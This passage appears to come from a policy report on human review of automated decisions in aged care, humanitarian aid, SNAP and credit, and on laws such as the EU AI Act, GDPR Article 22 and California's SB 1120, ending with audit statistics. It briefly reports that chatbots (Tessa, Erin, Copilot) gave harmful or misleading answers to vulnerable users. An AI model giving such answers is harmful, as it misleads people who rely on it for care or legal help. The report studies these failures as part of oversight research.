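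The government prefers a narrower remedy, a review route for exceptional circumstances that it expects to open in January 2027. Under the plan Rae outlined in July, a delegate who thinks a result is wrong could refer the case to the department's secretary, who would have discretion to change it. This would restore a human override but move it from the person who met the applicant to a distant office. It would also give the department control over how many cases count as exceptional. The government has also commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

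### How far the case supports the claim

The case moderately supports the claim that cost pressure reduces human review. The government adopted the algorithm through a budget process, and its minister later opposed the override partly because of the cost. But the department also had a real problem with unequal decisions, and the evidence that the budget removed the override comes from reporters' summaries. The likely mechanism was the cost of the care that assessors might have approved, rather than a shortage of reviewers. Assessors were already spending up to three hours on a case, so letting them correct a level would have taken little extra time.

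The case gives less support to the claim that human review is weakest where testing is poorest. The department removed the override for every applicant for ongoing home support, whether or not the trial had included many people like them. A deployer that matched review to its evidence would have kept the override at least for people with rare diseases and for groups with few test results. The department refused to do this for First Nations people, which shows that it didn't use review to make up for gaps in testing, but First Nations applicants had no less review than anyone else.

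Judging by the changed decisions and individual cases, assessors could probably have prevented some wrongful denials. Nobody has measured how many, or how often assessors would have replaced a correct level with a wrong one. The independent review could find out by asking clinicians to choose a level for each of a random sample of completed assessments, including the assessors' notes but not the algorithm's result.

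## Budget, survey and field evidence from humanitarian aid

Aid agencies have been losing both staff and data, whereas Australia's health department kept its aged-care assessors and had data from 22,000 trial assessments. The same shrinking budget pays for the aid, the people who could check an AI system and the household surveys that could reveal its errors, so a single cut can reduce both human review and testing.

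ALNAP, a network that studies how well humanitarian aid works, estimates that funding fell 30 per cent, from $47.5 billion in 2022 to $33.3 billion in 2025. The sector lost up to 23 per cent of its jobs in 2025, and aid reached 64 million fewer people than in 2024, according to Federalna's *Humanitarni sistem pred jednim od najvećih slomova od Drugog svjetskog rata* (2026). By December 2025, 17 large organisations alone had announced more than 31,000 job losses, according to ALNAP's *Humanitarian Year in Review* (2025).

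### Who lost their jobs

Local organisations cut staff more often than international ones. In a UN survey in February 2025, 55 per cent of local and national organisations reported staff cuts, compared with 45 per cent of international charities and 37 per cent of UN bodies. In Somalia, 95 per cent of local organisations had laid people off by October, and 75 per cent had closed field offices or project sites. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, reduced its presence in about 185 locations.

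Local staff are often best placed to notice an AI error. A field worker who speaks the language can hear that a translation is wrong, and one who knows the village may know that the new motorbike at a family's house belongs to a cousin. But these surveys counted jobs of every kind, and probably few of the people who left were reviewing AI.

The cuts also affect appeals. CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026* (2026) lists community engagement and safeguarding among the first functions organisations cut. Community engagement staff often run the help desks and hotlines where people complain about being left off an aid list. Without them, a family that an algorithm has wrongly excluded may have nobody to complain to.

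### Fewer surveys to test against

The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food-aid agency, conducted about 800,000 interviews in 2025, down from 1.1 million in 2024. Eighteen of its offices monitored conditions in real time, compared with 35 in 2022. These figures come from the Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought*, an article co-written by a WFP director. In Sudan, where there was famine, aid organisations and their partners carried out fewer than half of the child-malnutrition surveys planned for 2025.

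WFP stopped monitoring some areas that it thought less vulnerable, and its teams went from two rounds of household surveys a year to one. If WFP is wrong about an area it no longer monitors, it has no new interviews to correct the mistake. A 27 per cent cut in interviews would have done limited damage if spread evenly, because a survey's margin of error depends on the square root of the number of interviews and would have widened by only about 17 per cent.

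WFP now uses AI to get more from the data it has left. With Google Research, it can forecast households' food consumption 30 days ahead with 95 per cent accuracy. Overall accuracy can be high even when forecasts for a small group are often wrong. Suppose WFP checks the forecasts for 1,000 households, 50 of them displaced by fighting. If the model is wrong about 25 of the displaced households and 25 of the other 950, it is still 95 per cent accurate overall. If surveyors stop visiting the displaced households, the measured accuracy rises to 97 per cent, although the forecasts have not improved.

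The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Changes to data availability on HDX in 2025* (2026) reports that up-to-date data also became scarcer in 11 of the 20 categories the centre tracks on HDX, its platform for sharing data among aid organisations.

Even so, data availability fell less overall than the budget cuts might suggest. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (2026) estimates that 68 per cent of crisis data in 22 humanitarian operations was available and up to date, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. Agencies limited the decline with short-term measures and gave priority to data work in places with UN response plans. But the estimate measures only whether current data exist, so a survey with half its former sample could still count as available.

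Surveys are cheap compared with the aid they direct. WFP spends about $30 million a year on all its data collection, or less than $40 an interview even if interviews account for the whole sum. Restoring the 300,000 lost interviews would therefore cost at most about $11 million, or 0.03 per cent of humanitarian funding in 2025. The Center for Global Development calls the early-warning system that uses these data a public good. An agency that pays for a survey bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with donors, governments and other agencies, so each has a reason to let another pay.

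ALNAP describes a related feedback loop. Agencies tend to keep offices in the areas they have prioritized, and their presence there then helps determine whom they target. Needs elsewhere can grow without anyone counting them. An AI system trained on the resulting data would learn most about the places where agencies already work.

### What aid workers report about AI

Aid workers have taken up AI much faster than their employers. Coppi (2026), in *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI*, a report for the digital-rights group Access Now, cites a 2025 survey of about 2,500 aid workers. Some 93 per cent had tried AI tools, but only 8 per cent of organisations had integrated them. Sixty-nine per cent chose commercial products such as ChatGPT and Claude. The survey report, *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?*, adds that about 64 per cent had received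 little or no AI training from their organisation, and only about 22 per cent said their organisation had a formal AI policy.

People who use AI may have been more likely to answer, so 93 per cent is probably too high for aid workers in general. The survey also counted workers rather than employers, so a large agency could appear many times in the figures for organisations. A person who has "tried AI" may have used it to polish an email rather than to decide who gets food.

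Informal use of AI is a problem for testing. Coppi reports that very few workers use paid accounts and that free versions often perform worse, so a published test of a company's best model may be a poor guide to the version on a field worker's phone. If her employer doesn't know she uses it, nobody will have arranged for a colleague to check the output.

### How an aid agency acquires AI

Whether anyone has to examine an AI system depends largely on how it enters the organisation. Coppi interviewed 70 people in aid, government, research and business, and identified four main routes:

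| Route | Example | Process it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| The agency buys or licenses a tool | A paid data-analysis service | The normal purchasing process |
| The agency builds or adapts a tool, alone or with a partner | A custom chatbot | A mix of purchasing and project management |
| Staff start using a tool themselves | A chatbot on a personal phone | None, or at most IT access controls |
| A supplier adds AI to a product already in use | A software update | An update notice or new terms and conditions |

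Even normal purchasing may not include a local test or a requirement for human review. None of the organisations Coppi consulted had an official procedure for buying algorithmic systems. Most looked for AI by searching product descriptions for keywords. They were more likely to examine a request from a protection team, which works with people at risk of violence or abuse, than one from an administrative office. Prioritising requests this way is sensible when time is scarce, but it can miss an office tool that ends up sorting aid applications.

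Several people with experience of technology partnerships said that the agency and the company each trusted the other to assess the risks. That left nobody responsible for making sure an assessment existed or was any good.

A supplier's upgrade can undo a safe choice made years earlier. The company behind Karim, a prototype chatbot for displaced young people in Lebanon, later supplied a chatbot called Tessa to an American eating-disorder charity. Tessa originally gave answers that researchers had written in advance. The company then added generative AI in an upgrade, and Tessa began giving potentially harmful advice. The charity said that nobody had told it about the change, while the company said its contract allowed the upgrade. Tests of the original Tessa would not have shown whether the upgraded version was safe.

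More paperwork may not help, because purchasing teams are short of staff and technical skills. Some of Coppi's interviewees thought that further forms would slow useful experiments without preventing much harm. A small charity also has little power to make a large technology company answer its questions.

### Togo's phone-based cash payments

Some deployers test software carefully in poor countries and still let it make the decision, as Togo's Novissi programme did during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government wanted to give cash to the poorest people in rural areas but had no national register of household incomes. It worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a team of researchers to estimate from phone records who was poor.

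Surveyors phoned thousands of mobile subscribers and asked about their living conditions, and researchers used the answers to estimate how much each household consumed. The researchers then trained a model to identify which patterns of calls, texts, data use and mobile-money transfers went with poverty. The government applied the model to other subscribers in the country's 100 poorest cantons (small local districts). People could qualify if the model put their consumption below $1.25 a day, and the money went to their phones.

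Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues evaluated the system in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). Some of them had helped to design it. An exclusion error occurs when a programme leaves out someone poor enough to qualify. The phone model made 4 to 21 per cent fewer of these errors than the geographic methods the government had considered, such as paying everyone in the poorest areas. But it made 9 to 35 per cent more than methods that would have required a full register of households.

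These are relative changes, so many poor people could still miss out on aid. If a geographic method left out 60 of every 100 eligible people, the phone model would leave out between 47 and 58. The comparison covered only people with phone records, and someone without a phone could not receive a score.

Novissi shows that AI used in poor countries is sometimes tested locally. Its developers trained and tested the model on people in Togo and compared it with methods the government could have used. The programme also didn't remove caseworkers to save money, since Togo had no system of caseworkers assessing rural households' incomes. But it depended on new interviews, so a government that copied Novissi without paying for a survey would have no local data to train the model and no way to measure its exclusion errors.

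### Jordan's ranking of poor families

Jordan's Takaful programme ranks families by estimated poverty because its budget can't support everyone who applies. The National Aid Fund, a government agency, runs the programme with World Bank financing. Human Rights Watch documented it in *Automated Neglect* (2023). The algorithm uses 57 indicators, including a household's water and electricity use and whether it owns a car.

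These indicators can mislead. A poor family in a badly insulated home may use more electricity than a richer one, and a labourer may need an old car to reach work. Human Rights Watch described families in hardship whom the ranking appeared to treat as too well off, and criticised the accuracy of the underlying data. It recommended moving towards social protection for everyone instead of trying to perfect the formula. The World Bank defended poverty targeting as a cost-effective way to help the neediest people on a limited budget.

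The interviews show how errors can happen, but not how often they do. Researchers would also need to compare the formula with the alternatives, as Aiken and colleagues did in Togo, because officials choosing by hand might make more mistakes.

A human reviewer can make the selection of families fairer, but a fixed budget also limits how many families can be helped. If the programme has money for 100 families and the reviewer adds one that was wrongly excluded, another has to come off the list. In Takaful, cost pressure therefore causes some exclusion directly, by setting the cut-off, whether or not it reduces human review.

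### Chatbots for refugees

The International Rescue Committee, a large aid charity, has built human review into Signpost AI, which provides information to people in crises. Coppi writes that the Signpost team considers language models unfit for use without safeguards. The model may draw only on sources staff have approved, and the automated chatbots handle only low-risk questions. People also moderate, evaluate and correct the system.

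An informed deployer would divide the work this way. An automatic answer about an asylum deadline can do more harm than one about a clinic's opening hours, so the asylum question deserves a person's time. Signpost publishes its test reports, and Coppi calls the results encouraging. But a closely supervised pilot doesn't show how well the safeguards would work with fewer moderators. Even a seemingly simple question can get a wrong automated answer in a poorly tested language.

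Ireland's Department of Justice closed its phone line for asylum seekers in August 2024, and its automated email replies directed them to a chatbot called Erin. A disclaimer warned that Erin might be inaccurate, but users had no other obvious way to get an answer. Human rights activists found that the chatbot misled users about legal and administrative procedures. The department has since withdrawn it.

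The department also deployed Microsoft Copilot as part of a larger cloud contract, without a separate purchasing process. The justice minister said staff had tested Copilot internally. When outside experts repeated the test with questions from the customer-service team, most of the answers were wrong or misleading.

### The case for doing more with less

In WFP's most persuasive examples, AI finds people aid workers would otherwise have missed. During an emergency in 2025, WFP and the non-profit Flowminder used mobile-phone data to infer where people had fled, and WFP then delivered emergency rations to 70,000 newly displaced people. After that year's earthquake in Myanmar, a system developed with a Singaporean university mapped the damage from free radar images, at a fraction of the cost of commercial satellite images.

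A mistake in these uses is often easier to correct than a wrongful denial. A team sent to a village that was wrongly mapped as damaged will notice on arrival, but nobody may go to a damaged village that the map misses. Field reports and surveys are the main protection against missing a village this way, and WFP has less money for them.

In the World Economic Forum article *It's time for a humanitarian efficiency revolution. Here's how*, the IRC argues that forecasting can help agencies protect more people with fewer resources. Its teams in Somalia and Nigeria use satellite images, climate models and AI to predict floods and droughts, then position supplies and staff in advance. Such early action returns up to $7 for every dollar spent, according to the article. That figure compares acting early with acting late, so it doesn't measure how much AI adds to ordinary forecasting or what happens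 when the forecast is wrong.

The argument that AI is better than nothing applies where an agency has no other way to find people in need, but it is weaker where the agency has just cancelled the survey it used to find them. The Center for Global Development, which doesn't present AI as a substitute for interviews, warns that algorithms can only be as good as their data and asks donors to prevent a collapse in data collection.

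### Documented cuts and warnings

The loss of interviews, jobs and field offices and the closure of the Irish phone line are well documented, but none of these records shows that an aid agency saved money by dismissing the people who reviewed an AI system. The link between the cuts and weaker review of AI is inferred from what those staff and surveys could have done. In Ireland, a human service closed while a chatbot remained, but the deployer was a government department and its reason for closing the line is unclear.

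Some of the strongest statements are forecasts. Heilprin (2026), in *Aid cuts erode humanitarian data as U.N. seeks $8B*, reports that monitoring systems and assessments are at risk, not that they have already gone. Some experts told Coppi that the sector had recorded no concrete harm from AI. Others replied that nobody systematically looks for it, and the loss of surveys and complaint staff makes this reply more convincing.

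Cost pressure can also keep agencies from adopting AI. Most of the systems Coppi mapped were still experiments or pilots, and senior managers said they found it hard to justify the large initial investment for uncertain gains. DEEP, a platform that had helped aid workers analyse crisis information since the 2015 Nepal earthquake, closed in 2025 for lack of money. Staff at an agency that can't afford its own tested system may still use a free chatbot, and that use won't appear in the agency's budget or purchasing records.

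## Laws that require a human decision-maker

Lawmakers can respond to unreviewed AI by requiring a person to make the decision. SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, has had such a rule for decades. Since 2025 it has also had a large financial penalty for some kinds of error, which gives the person deciding more reason to look for those errors than for others.

### How SNAP counts errors

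Each state checks a random sample of the households it pays. Its *payment error rate* is its overpayments plus its underpayments, divided by the total it paid in benefits. If a state pays out $1,000, overpaying some households by a total of $70 and underpaying others by a total of $20, its error rate is 9 per cent, because the two kinds of error don't cancel out. The national rate in 2025 was 10.62 per cent, of which overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points and underpayments 1.33, according to CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*.

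The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. Under the 2025 budget law, states with payment error rates of 6 per cent or more must start paying a share on 1 October 2027. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) gives the number of states in each error-rate band.

| Error rate in fiscal year 2025 | Share of benefits the state would owe | States | Bill on $1 billion of benefits |
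|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6% | None | 9 | $0 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | 6 | $50 million |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | 16 | $100 million |
| 10% to 13.32% | 15% | 13 | $150 million |
| Above 13.32% | None until fiscal year 2029 or later | 6, plus Washington, D.C. | $0 at first |

For the first year, a state can use its 2026 rate instead if that is lower. Because the worst performers get a delay, a state at 13.2 per cent would owe 15 per cent of its benefit costs that year, while one at 13.4 per cent would owe nothing.

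On 6 December 2026, the leaders of Congress's agriculture committees released a compromise farm bill that would delay cost sharing until fiscal year 2030 (Higham, *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*, 2026). They want a vote before the end of the year (MPR News, *U.S. farm bill text released, calls for food-aid program renewal*, 2026).

Another part of the 2025 law, in effect since 1 October 2026, raised states' share of SNAP's administrative costs from about 50 per cent to 75 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill* (2026). A caseworker who costs $80,000 a year therefore costs the state $60,000 instead of $40,000. This makes human review more expensive for states, although the law also gives them a reason to do more of it.

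That reason is very strong near a threshold. A state that pays $1 billion in benefits and cuts its error rate from 6.1 to 5.9 per cent corrects $2 million of errors and avoids a $50 million bill, which is $25 for each dollar corrected. The rate also depends partly on chance, because it is estimated from a sample. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, find that states' bills will vary considerably from year to year through chance alone. A comparison of states just above and just below 6 per cent would be fairer as a result, because chance alone may separate them.

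### What the error rate leaves out

Wrongly turning a family away doesn't count towards a state's payment error rate. The government measures such mistakes separately, and they don't affect the state's bill. A state can therefore lower its error rate by refusing eligible people whose cases are easy to get wrong.

Suppose an office pays 1,000 households $200 a month each, or $200,000 in total. Fifty of them are farm workers with seasonal incomes. The office makes $4,000 of payment errors in their cases and $10,000 in the other 950, so its error rate is 7 per cent. If it wrongly refuses all 50 farm workers, it makes $10,000 of payment errors on $190,000 of benefits. Its error rate falls to 5.3 per cent, and a state with that rate would owe nothing.

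It is disputed whether the coming penalty is pushing states to drop eligible households from SNAP. The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, and *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing* (Corinth, 2026) describes the concern that this pressure caused much of the fall. But the 2025 law also extended work requirements to more people, which would have reduced the number even if every state had judged every case correctly.

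### AI that reads cases

MiCARA, Michigan's AI tool for spotting likely payment errors, checks cases before the state approves them. In three months it reviewed 17,500 cases and found $150,000 of potential errors, or less than $9 a case. The state hasn't disclosed how often the tool flags correct cases. The American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch has requested records about the tool, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026).

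Nevada spent about $1 million on software from SAS that gives each case a risk score. SAS reported that the software helped caseworkers find $130,000 of overpayments a month in its first two months. Nevada says the software has not led to wrongful denials or delays. Blake reports that West Virginia paid nearly $900,000 for the same product and expects it to be fully working by early 2027, and that Florida's lawmakers have approved $4 million for a machine-learning system.

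In May and June 2026, the Urban Institute and APHSA, an association of state and local human services agencies, surveyed states about these tools. Of the 39 states that replied, 16 were already introducing tools that flag high-risk cases, and another 15 were considering them.

The survey is also evidence that cost pressure does not always reduce human review. Twenty-two states had increased their staff or were considering it, and 28 were doing more case reviews to find the causes of errors. But 16 named a hiring freeze or cut as a risk once cost sharing begins, and 15 had put less effort into paying benefits on time.

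The cost-shifting theory predicts this pattern, in which a penalty for payment errors leads states to check payments more closely but gives them no reason to check refusals. David Knezek, the chief operating officer of Michigan's health and human services department, told state senators that staff could review relatively few cases by hand. With AI, he said, the department could scan every case before paying and focus on those most likely to raise the error rate (States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026)). That aim gives the department no reason to use the tool to look for eligible families whom the state has turned away.

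### Who has to make a SNAP decision

The law requires *merit personnel* (public employees hired under civil-service rules) to interview SNAP applicants and decide whether they qualify. Others, including contractors' staff, may screen applications, explain the programme, help people apply and collect documents. The rule covers refusals as well as approvals, so it protects every applicant.

The US Department of Agriculture's February 2025 memo, *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP*, explains how automation fits this rule. States need only notify the department before they use certain bots that follow fixed rules. In Georgia, a bot fills in some renewal applications and marks any mismatches, and a merit worker then decides. In Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico, software processes routine household reports on its own if nothing has changed.

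These bots mostly keep benefits going, but one in Texas can start the process of ending them. It compares SNAP records with death records. If it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it updates the case and sends a notice that benefits will stop. If the death record is wrong, the recipient has to correct it.

States need advance approval for AI and for any automation the memo doesn't list, including tools that flag files for extra review, as Michigan's and Nevada's do. A state must explain how it will limit bias, monitor accuracy, and audit individual actions if someone appeals, and how the tool will affect merit workers' duties. These requirements are sensible, but the memo doesn't set a maximum error rate or specify how long a merit worker should spend on a case.

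USDA's memo *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (May 2026) may change which staff decide SNAP cases. In 2025, a federal personnel office advised that states could choose their own staffing methods where no other law required a particular one. USDA is still reviewing how this advice fits with SNAP's merit rule, but has meanwhile invited states to propose demonstration projects in which non-merit staff certify cases. The memo does not repeal the rule or allow software to decide cases.

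The House of Representatives' farm bill would give states wider authority to use non-merit staff for certification, according to APHSA's *Farm Bill Proposed Text Summary House Version* (2026). FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group that opposes the change, says the bill would let private contractors do the work, though states couldn't explicitly reward them for delaying or denying benefits. The December compromise, the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2026* (2026), has a section called "Staffing flexibility demonstration project", which suggests a more limited trial.

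A contractor's employee can review a case as carefully as a civil servant can. But civil-service protection makes it easier for a reviewer to approve an application that a manager would rather refuse, and a contractor may lose its contract if its client's error rate rises.

A state can also keep the merit rule in name only. Michigan says its eligibility specialists remain responsible for every decision. Wrongly approving a flagged case may add to the state's error rate, but wrongly refusing one doesn't. A specialist could comply with the rule by following every flag without reading the file.

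### Indiana's experiment with fewer caseworkers

When Indiana hired IBM to modernise its welfare offices in 2006, state employees kept the final decision on eligibility, as federal law required. Software and contractors did the rest of the work, and call centres and scanned documents replaced much of the contact between applicants and local caseworkers. The system reached about two-thirds of the state's counties before the governor cancelled the contract in 2009.

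In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023), Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer compared counties that had switched with those that hadn't yet. A year after the switch, 15 per cent fewer people received SNAP than otherwise would have. Cash assistance fell by 24 per cent and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, by 4 per cent. People who lost benefits at renewal tended to be needier than those who kept them.

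This study is some of the best evidence on what happens when an agency automates the work around a decision and leaves a person to approve it. The state employees could reject the contractor's work, but they couldn't assess a missing document or an interview that never took place. The merit rule may still have kept some people from losing benefits, but no known study has compared SNAP decisions with and without it. The new demonstration projects could make that comparison if states assigned cases to merit and non-merit staff at random.

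### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers many more kinds of decisions than SNAP's rule, but it doesn't require a person to make each one. It protects people affected by "high-risk" systems, including systems that decide who gets public benefits, score people's credit or price health insurance.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and, for many decisions about individuals, tell those individuals that the system is in use.

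The two articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed that year as part of the Digital Omnibus package postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The original act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring many of their older systems into compliance. Because the duties don't apply yet, there can't be any evidence that they have changed outcomes.

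A deployer could comply with Article 14 while doing little review. The article requires what Baum and Laux call a switch rather than a gate, so nobody has to approve each result. The exception is some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where two people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it. A benefits agency could train one official, give her the power to override the system and put her in charge of 1,000 refusals a week. A regulator might object that she lacks the necessary support, but the act sets no maximum caseload.

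The penalties are also weaker for some deployers in this field. A company that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its own public authorities can be fined and how much, so a welfare ministry may face a smaller fine than an insurer, or none. The act generally doesn't cover a deployer outside the EU whose results aren't used there, such as a Kenyan agency that ranks Kenyan families for aid.

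### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

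The word "solely" weakens the article, because a deployer can try to avoid it by adding a person who approves whatever the software recommends. Regulators don't count such approval as human review. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic and ordered the company to explain the automated decisions.

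In another case, the human decision-maker and the software were in different companies. A bank turned down a loan applicant after getting her credit score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and it refused to give details, calling them a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision.

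The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to grant a contract. The court reasoned that people would otherwise have a gap in their protection, because the lender would be responsible for the decision but unable to explain the score, and the company that could explain it would have no duty to do so.

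The judgment matters beyond lending because many caseworkers and doctors also receive a score from another organisation. But the court didn't specify how often a lender must depart from a score to show that it isn't drawing strongly on scores. A lender could appear to comply by asking staff to note a second reason for every refusal, whether or not that reason had affected the decision.

No known study has measured whether the judgment reduced the number of people wrongly refused credit. The judgment most clearly changed who has to answer the applicant's questions.

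### California's SB 1120

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, is the law closest to the insurance cases, where doctors had been signing refusals in seconds. It took effect on 1 January 2025 and bars health insurers' AI and other software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide that care isn't medically necessary.

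The law also requires the software to take into account the patient's own medical history and circumstances, not only data about a group. An insurer that used a model like nH Predict would have to show that it considered more than how long similar patients had needed care. State regulators can inspect the software, and insurers must periodically review how well it works.

The law excludes millions of Californians because it applies only to state-regulated insurance. It generally doesn't protect people in Medicare Advantage, including those in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, or employees whose companies pay for their care directly instead of buying insurance.

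An insurer could also comply in name only. The law requires a competent professional but sets no minimum time for reading a file, so a doctor could still reject claims in batches. Refusing a claim because a form is incomplete or the policy excludes the treatment may not count as a decision about medical necessity, which gives insurers some reason to describe refusals in those terms.

California required licensed professionals to make such refusals before SB 1120, so the new law mainly added rules about software. No known evaluation shows that it has reduced wrongful denials. The state publishes the results of independent reviews that patients request. Researchers could compare results from before and after 2025, though they would have to account for how few patients request a review.

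### Green's critique and the case for a named decision-maker

Ben Green argues that rules like these can do harm even when deployers follow them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found three common approaches: restricting fully automated decisions, requiring that officials be able to override the software, and requiring that their involvement be meaningful. All three assume that people can oversee the software effectively.

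Green's first objection is that human reviewers mostly can't catch an algorithm's errors, and the low catch rates in many experiments support him. He argues that oversight rules therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency that would struggle to defend an unreliable algorithm can point to the official who checks it. If the algorithm then causes harm, the blame falls on that official instead of on the managers who bought the software or the company that built it.

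States' assurances about SNAP fit this description. When asked about its case reader, Michigan said staff remained responsible, but it hasn't published the tool's false-flag rate. This doesn't prove the merit rule made the tool easier to adopt, since a state facing a bill for millions of dollars might have bought it anyway. Green's claim about legitimacy is plausible, but to test it, researchers would need to compare similar agencies with and without an oversight rule.

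Supporters of these rules can reply that a named person who can change the result makes an appeal possible. The claimant knows whom to ask for reasons, and the official can correct a mistake without waiting for a programmer. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that people on welfare were entitled to a hearing before losing their benefits, with an impartial decision-maker who would state the reasons and evidence for the decision. Australia's Senate took a similar view of aged care when it voted to restore the override.

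The duty to have a person decide can also help people who did not get a proper review. The Australian ombudsman could find 964 benefit cancellations unlawful because the law required an official to exercise judgement and the software had skipped that step. In the UnitedHealth case, part of the lawsuit survived because the insurer had promised in its documents that clinical staff would make the decisions. Without that law or that promise, the people affected would have had to show that the results were wrong, which is much harder when the software is secret.

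A right to human review is not enough on its own. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents people on benefits, told States Newsroom that under Michigan's earlier unemployment system, people could reach a human only by appealing to a judge, and that this review was meaningless because nobody could explain the software's findings. She still wants people who know the limits of Michigan's SNAP tool to review it, and says that agency officials must be accountable for the results.

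Green and his critics partly address different stages. His evidence is strongest against relying on a reviewer to prevent errors, while the case for a named decision-maker is strongest once someone has noticed an error and complained. Because few people appeal, correcting errors after a complaint can't replace preventing them.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its reviewers can do what the agency expects of them. The public would be able to examine both the justification and the evidence before the agency adopted the algorithm. Under that standard, Michigan could not cite its specialists as a safeguard until it published how often MiCARA flags correct cases and how often the specialists notice the mistake.

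## Requirements to test locally before reducing human review

Green's standard applies when an agency adopts an algorithm. A regulator or funder could set a similar standard for deployers that want to cut human review, and allow the cut only after tests on local cases show that serious errors are rare. The deployer would go through four stages, with a rule agreed in advance for restoring full review.

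| Stage | Who decides the case | What the deployer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Local validation | Staff have already decided it | How often the software gets past local cases wrong |
| Shadow trial | Staff, without seeing the software's result | How the software handles live cases, including missing documents and bad connections |
| Review of every case | Staff, who see the result and can change it | Whether reviewers catch the remaining errors |
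| Review of a sample | The software, with staff checking some cases | Whether the error rate stays low |

Testing on past cases costs little, but those cases contain the office's old mistakes. If staff wrongly refused farm workers in the past, software that does the same will look accurate, so experts should recheck the old decisions first. In the shadow trial, staff don't see the software's results, so automation bias can't inflate their agreement with it.

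### How many cases a test needs

Suppose testers check *n* cases and find no serious errors, such as refusing a family that qualifies. They may have been lucky. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no serious errors in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. The testers can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

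A hundred cases without a serious error show only that the serious error rate is probably below 3 per cent. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 cases without one, which would cost $18,000 to review at $6 each. To allow for one serious error and still show this, they need about 4,750 cases. They should choose the number of cases in advance, because an office that extends the test whenever it fails gets extra chances to pass by luck.

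The calculation assumes that testers recognise every serious error. If they notice half, finding none in 3,000 cases shows only that the rate of serious errors is below 2 in 1,000.

Each language or group also needs its own test, since 3,000 clean cases in English are little evidence of how the system performs in Spanish. An office that serves people in five languages would need 15,000 cases, which would cost $90,000.

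### Errors hidden in an average

Suppose the software gets 1 per cent of cases wrong for 95 per cent of applicants, and 20 per cent wrong for the other 5 per cent. The average error rate is only 1.95 per cent (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%), but more than half of the errors affect the smaller group.

A random audit of 100 cases would include only about five from that group. An auditor can learn much more by choosing a set number from each group.

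| Audit | Cases from the small group | Errors expected among them | Chance of finding none of them | Cost at $6 a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | about 5 | 1 | 37% | $600 |
| 50 from each group | 50 | 10 | about 1 in 70,000 | $600 |
| 100 from each group | 100 | 20 | almost zero | $1,200 |
| 2,000 at random | about 100 | 20 | almost zero | $12,000 |

Splitting the same 100 reviews equally between the two groups costs nothing extra. The auditor can still estimate the overall error rate by weighting the groups' results at 95 and 5 per cent, and in this example the estimate is about as precise as one from a random sample. If the small group's cases need a specialist at $30 each, the cost of auditing 50 cases from each group rises to $1,800.

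The office must record details such as language and type of income so that it knows which group each case belongs to. It should also keep some purely random checks, because the software may do badly on a group that nobody thought to list.

### When to bring full review back

Suppose the office accepts an error rate of 1 per cent and rechecks 200 decisions from each group every month, so it expects about two errors in each sample. If it restores full review for a group whenever it finds six or more errors, chance alone will trigger the rule about once in five years. If the group's error rate rises to 5 per cent, the next sample has a better than 90 per cent chance of triggering it. The checks cost $1,200 a month for each group.

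Full review should resume after certain events, even if no errors have appeared. A supplier's update can change how the software behaves, as it did with the eating-disorder chatbot, and a new law can make a previously correct program wrong, as in the case of Australian job seekers.

The rule is useless if the office has dismissed its reviewers. A regulator could require a reserve of trained staff, or make the office stop automatic refusals and keep paying claimants until someone can read their cases. The second option would also give the office a financial reason to keep enough reviewers.

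### Audits with planted cases

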